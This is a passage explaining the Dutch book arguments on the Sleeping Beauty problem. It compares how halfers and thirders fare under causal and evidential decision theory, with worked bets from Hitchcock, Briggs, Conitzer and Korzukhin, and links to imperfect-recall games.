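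| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Several philosophers have used Dutch books to try to settle what credence Beauty should have in heads. The credence that makes her lose money depends on whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory.

### Offers that give away the day

A thirder appears vulnerable to a Dutch book. She knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so she violates Reflection. Suppose a bookie sells her an even $15 bet on heads on Sunday. On Monday he sells her a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $20 on heads, which is fair if her credence in tails is 2/3. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $10, so she loses $5 either way.

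Hitchcock described these bets in 2004 to show what is wrong with them. They guarantee a loss only if the bookie never offers the second bet on a Tuesday. If he offers it at every waking, Beauty wins it twice on tails and finishes $5 ahead. If he offers it only on Mondays and she knows this, she learns from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she refuses. The bookie can therefore take her money only by misleading her about when he makes his offers. This is true even if he does not know the day and someone else keeps him away on Tuesday.

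Hitchcock's remedy is to have the bookie sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty. The bookie then has to offer the same bet at every waking, so Beauty learns nothing about the day or the coin from his offers, even if she knows his whole strategy in advance.

### Hitchcock's book against causal halfers

Under this restriction, Hitchcock found a Dutch book against halfers. Beauty bets $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads at each waking, all at even odds.

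| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT accepts all of these bets. When she wakes, she can't affect what she does at any other waking, so she values each bet on its own, at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. A bonus of a few cents per bet would make her prefer accepting to declining.

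A halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet, as Frank Arntzenius anticipated in 2002. Beauty has the same information and motives at both wakings, so if she accepts now, she can be confident that she accepts both times if the coin landed tails. Accepting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5, and refusing is worth $0.

Foresight doesn't protect the causal halfer, because Hitchcock's bookie is persistent in Skyrms's sense and would still offer the waking bets if she refused Sunday's bet. She would accept them and either win $10 on heads or lose $20 on tails, an expected loss of $5. Accepting Sunday's bet as well makes that loss certain without increasing it.

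Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb objected that a halfer shouldn't bet at odds that match her credence here, because she bets twice as much if she is going to lose. This is a good reason for an evidential halfer to refuse, but not for a causal halfer, because she decides about only one $10 bet at each waking.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also found this objection unconvincing, but they had other worries about Hitchcock's book. To avoid them, they proposed a book in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before she makes her second bet. Lewis held that her credence in heads should then rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. With the stakes above, she would bet $15 on tails on Sunday, then accept a bet on Monday that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. She again loses $5 either way. Because she makes the second bet only once, it doesn't matter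 whether she follows CDT or EDT. The book fails against "double halfers", who keep their credence at 1/2 after learning the day.

These Dutch books assume that at each waking Beauty cares about the money she will have after the experiment. In a discussion of *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers*, one commenter says the bets would have to take a different form if she cared only about her own pleasure.

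Causal decision theorists can also deny that Hitchcock's book shows any irrationality. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a similar game in which causal players lose $5 while evidential players gain $5 on average. It replies that each player is paired with someone who follows the same theory, and that a causal player with a causal partner would have expected to lose $15 by choosing differently. On this view, Beauty's partner is her other waking self, and she does as well as she can given what that self does. A halfer may prefer to give up causal decision theory, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing by arguing that the theory is unsuitable for the problem.

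### Briggs's book against evidential thirders

In 2010 Briggs showed that a thirder who follows EDT can also accept bets that guarantee a loss. On Sunday she bets $15 on heads at even odds. At each waking she accepts a bet that wins $5 on tails and loses $20 on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday's bet on tails | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday's bet on tails | no bet | +$5 |
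| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she expects to win $5 twice if the coin landed tails. The waking bet is therefore worth (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 20 = $0 to her, and a small bonus is again enough to make her accept. A causal thirder counts only one win of $5, so the bet is worth (2/3) × 5 − (1/3) × 20 = −$3.33 to her and she refuses it.

The evidential thirder goes wrong by counting the second waking twice, first when she raises her credence in tails and again when she doubles the payoff. Write P(W) for Beauty's Sunday credence in a way W that the coin might land, N for the number of times she wakes in W, and X for what one waking bet would bring her in W. She accepts the bet if the sum for her combination of credence and rule is positive:

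| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Σ P(W) × X | Σ P(W) × N × X |
| Thirder | Σ P(W) × N × X | Σ P(W) × N² × X |

(Thirders also divide by the expected number of wakings, which doesn't affect the sign.)

Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers, who use the same sum, are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this kind. A likely reason is that the sum, P(W) × N × X added over heads and tails, is what Beauty would expect on Sunday to gain by accepting the bet at every waking. If she accepts only bets for which the sum is at least zero, and Sunday's bets are fair, then on Sunday she never expects to lose overall, so a sure loss is impossible, as in Skyrms's converse to Lewis's argument.

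The double counting can lower her expected payoff even without a bookie. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a choice between Left, which pays 5 on heads, and Right, which pays 2 at each waking on tails. On Sunday, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from always choosing Left and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from always choosing Right. An evidential thirder values Left at (1/3) × 5 = 5/3 and Right at (2/3) × 4 = 8/3, so she picks Right.

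### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's result assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against EDT that works on both halfers and thirders.

Beauty now wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. On Tuesday she again doesn't remember Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, the bookie sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite". He makes no offer in a grey room.

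| Monday's room, Tuesday's room | Early bet | Room bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 + $9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

The early bet has an expected gain of $1, so everyone accepts it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences include exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders should agree on a credence of 1/3 in each of those three. If Beauty follows causal decision theory, she values the room bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2 and refuses it.

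An evidential Beauty notices that she faces the same problem in a black room as in a white one. If she accepts in a white room, she would presumably accept in a black room too, and she wakes in a black room on two of the three remaining sequences. Accepting is therefore worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = $4 to her, so she accepts in both rooms and loses $2 for certain.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty sees white, she can rule out the sequence "black, grey", the only one in which accepting in a black room would cost her money. She therefore counts the gains from her disposition to accept in black rooms but not the losses.

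Beauty could escape the Dutch book by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black room. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some difference between her two sides. Beauty might learn from a brain scan that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white and black rooms, but she could equally learn that colour makes no difference, and one such case is enough for the Dutch book to work. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. At these stakes, she accepts whenever accepting in her current room raises her probability of accepting in the other room by more than 1/3.

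The argument also works without forgetting. Conitzer describes two psychological twins with a joint account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If they follow EDT and can't communicate, they lose the same $2. Conitzer concedes that a loss shared between two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than one person's loss, because rational players in a prisoner's dilemma can do badly together. But unlike those players, the twins want the same thing.

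This Dutch book relies on the agent's act being evidence about her other choices, or those of someone like her. It doesn't seem to carry over to cases in which an act is evidence about a brain lesion or the contents of a predictor's boxes. A defender of EDT could restrict the theory to such cases, though Conitzer doubts that there is a coherent way to do so.

### Korzukhin's book against causal thirders

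None of the Dutch books described so far works against causal thirders. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, claims to construct one that does, in a generalized version of the problem. Combined with Briggs's book, it would support halfing, because thirders would lose under either decision rule. It could also be combined with Hitchcock's book to argue against CDT, since causal agents would then lose with either credence. Korzukhin concludes that CDT fails because it lets an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

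An original example, much simpler than a full set of bets, illustrates this diagnosis. At each waking, Beauty may press a button. When the experiment ends, she pays $1 in total if she pressed at every waking and nothing if she never pressed. If she pressed at one waking but not at another, which could happen only on tails, she pays $10.

Suppose Beauty is certain that she presses whenever she wakes. If she is a causal thirder, she holds her other waking fixed, so not pressing now has an expected cost of (2/3) × 10 = $6.67, while pressing costs $1. She therefore presses, and pays $1 however the coin landed. A causal halfer also presses, since not pressing has an expected cost of $5. Both press to avoid a $10 penalty for acting differently at the two wakings, even though they are sure they will act the same way at both. An evidential Beauty compares pressing every time with never pressing,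 so she doesn't press and avoids the $1 loss.

Briggs's result doesn't protect the causal thirder here, because what she gains by pressing depends on what she does at the other waking. But a bookie couldn't be sure of winning her dollar. If she were certain that she never presses, pressing would look worse, so she could also settle on not pressing. Schwarz's best-equilibrium rule would require her not to press.

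The table shows which combinations each book defeats. A dash means that the book's author makes no claim about that combination.

| Book | Halfer, CDT | Halfer, EDT | Thirder, CDT | Thirder, EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | Loses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Draper and Pust | Loses, unless a double halfer | Loses, unless a double halfer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Briggs | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Loses |
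| Conitzer | Refuses | Loses | Refuses | Loses |
| Korzukhin | — | — | Loses | — |

If all five Dutch books succeed, every combination is vulnerable in at least one version of the problem. Even given Korzukhin's argument for halfing, the evidential halfer's position is then defensible only if she can answer the coloured-rooms case.

### Valuing the whole policy on Sunday

Beauty can avoid these losses by deciding on Sunday what to do whenever she wakes, and keeping to it. At that point she can add up what each waking offer would bring her if she always accepted it:

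- Hitchcock's bet on heads: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5
- Briggs's bet on tails: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −$5
- Conitzer's room bet: 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −$3
- The button: −$1

She should plan to refuse all the bets. In Hitchcock's and Briggs's cases, keeping to the plan only requires her to count every bet she would make. In a white room, keeping to it is harder because she must give weight to the sequence "black, grey" although she can see that it isn't the actual one. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging also gives weight to a possibility they know isn't actual.

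These sums use only Sunday's credence of 1/2 for each coin, not any waking credence. Halfers and thirders agree on Sunday's credence, so either can adopt the policy without changing her mind about what to believe on waking.

The policy makes her bet like a thirder in the original problem, where she would want at least 2 to 1 odds before betting on heads at every waking. But this depends on how the bookie settles the bets. Suppose he offers the bet at each waking but counts only one if she accepts twice. An even-odds $10 bet on heads is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on Sunday, so she would accept even odds. The new settlement rule changes her betting odds but gives her no new reason to change her waking credence.

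*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues for a credence of 1/3 by giving Beauty a different goal, the fastest growth of her wealth. Gamblers call this the Kelly criterion. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds whenever she wakes. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f on heads and by (1 + f)² on tails, so its average logarithmic growth is

0.5 × ln(1 − f) + 0.5 × 2 × ln(1 + f).

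This sum is highest when f is 1/3. A gambler who makes a single even bet and has credence p in winning should stake 2p − 1 of her wealth, which is also 1/3 if p is 2/3, so Beauty stakes what a thirder would. But the sum is again a Sunday average over the two ways the coin might land. An evidential halfer who wanted her wealth to grow fastest would stake the same fraction, so the calculation supports the thirder's odds more clearly than the thirder's credence.

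Game theorists study this difficulty under the name "choice under imperfect recall". Their standard example is an absentminded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, but can't tell the exits apart. Suppose taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p = 2/3.

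Suppose he follows this policy and reconsiders at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so a thirder's reasoning gives him credence 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. The causal expected value of leaving is (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. The value of continuing is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is his average payoff under the policy once he is past the first exit. The two values are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the policy.

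*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) generalizes this pairing of CDT with thirding and pairs EDT with a form of double halving. The two pairs have the same equilibria in games where the player never returns to a decision point without noticing. Conitzer's coloured-rooms example is such a game, since Beauty sees each colour at most once. But the agreement holds because this version of EDT treats a choice as evidence only about choices made with the same information, the restriction Conitzer rejects.

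*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that every game with imperfect recall has a CDT equilibrium, a policy that the player has no causal reason to abandon at any single decision point. Such an equilibrium can still be a poor policy. In the button example, pressing at every waking and never pressing are both CDT equilibria, but pressing at every waking costs a dollar more.
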